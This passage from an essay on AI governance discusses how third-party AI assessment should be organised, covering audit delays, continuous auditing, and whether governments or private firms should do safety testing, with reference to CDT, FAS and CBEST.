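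The Center for Democracy and Technology names eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The warning about neglected harms also applies to the industry's plans, which mostly concern catastrophes.

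### Delay, and whether governments should do the testing

Thorough testing takes more time than developers want to give it. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, and some developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an audit of each one could be obsolete before it was finished. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company continuously and examining each new model mainly for what has changed. The auditor would then already know the safeguards when a model arrives, which could shorten the wait considerably, but a model with new abilities would still need to be tested with new attacks.

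Others worry more about building the system too early. *Trust but Verify* warns that hasty rules could entrench ineffective policies, while late ones could leave people exposed. There is little reason to postpone grants, training and better record-keeping, which would be useful whichever tests turn out to work, but setting compulsory pass marks now would be much riskier.

The remaining dispute is whether a private industry should do this work at all. Government testers don't need a developer's business, can hold classified information about weapons, and in Britain already do some of the best red-teaming. A single public institute could also keep its specialists together instead of dividing them among three firms, which by the estimate above would reduce the number of people needed by more than 20.

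Advocates of private testing reply that a government laboratory may be too slow to invent the tests it needs. The Federation of American Scientists' memo adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of politics. It concludes that Congress should have private auditors do the assessments under federal oversight. The argument about independence is weaker in countries whose institutes have more protection from politics. Private auditing also doesn't remove politics entirely, because a government could still pressure the body that accredits the auditors.

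Dividing the testing between governments and private firms seems more sensible than leaving it all to either. Governments are better placed to test whether models can help people build weapons and to repeat private tests whose results look doubtful. Private firms can run the more numerous tests that need no state secrets. A public testing institute would also give the regulator access to people who can recognise a weak test.

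Neither kind of tester can make a developer act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and the Belfer study supports her view, since many of its findings have no documented response. Under CBEST, a bank's supervisors follow up on its repairs, whereas the White House accord leaves oversight of the response to a committee of the developer's own board.
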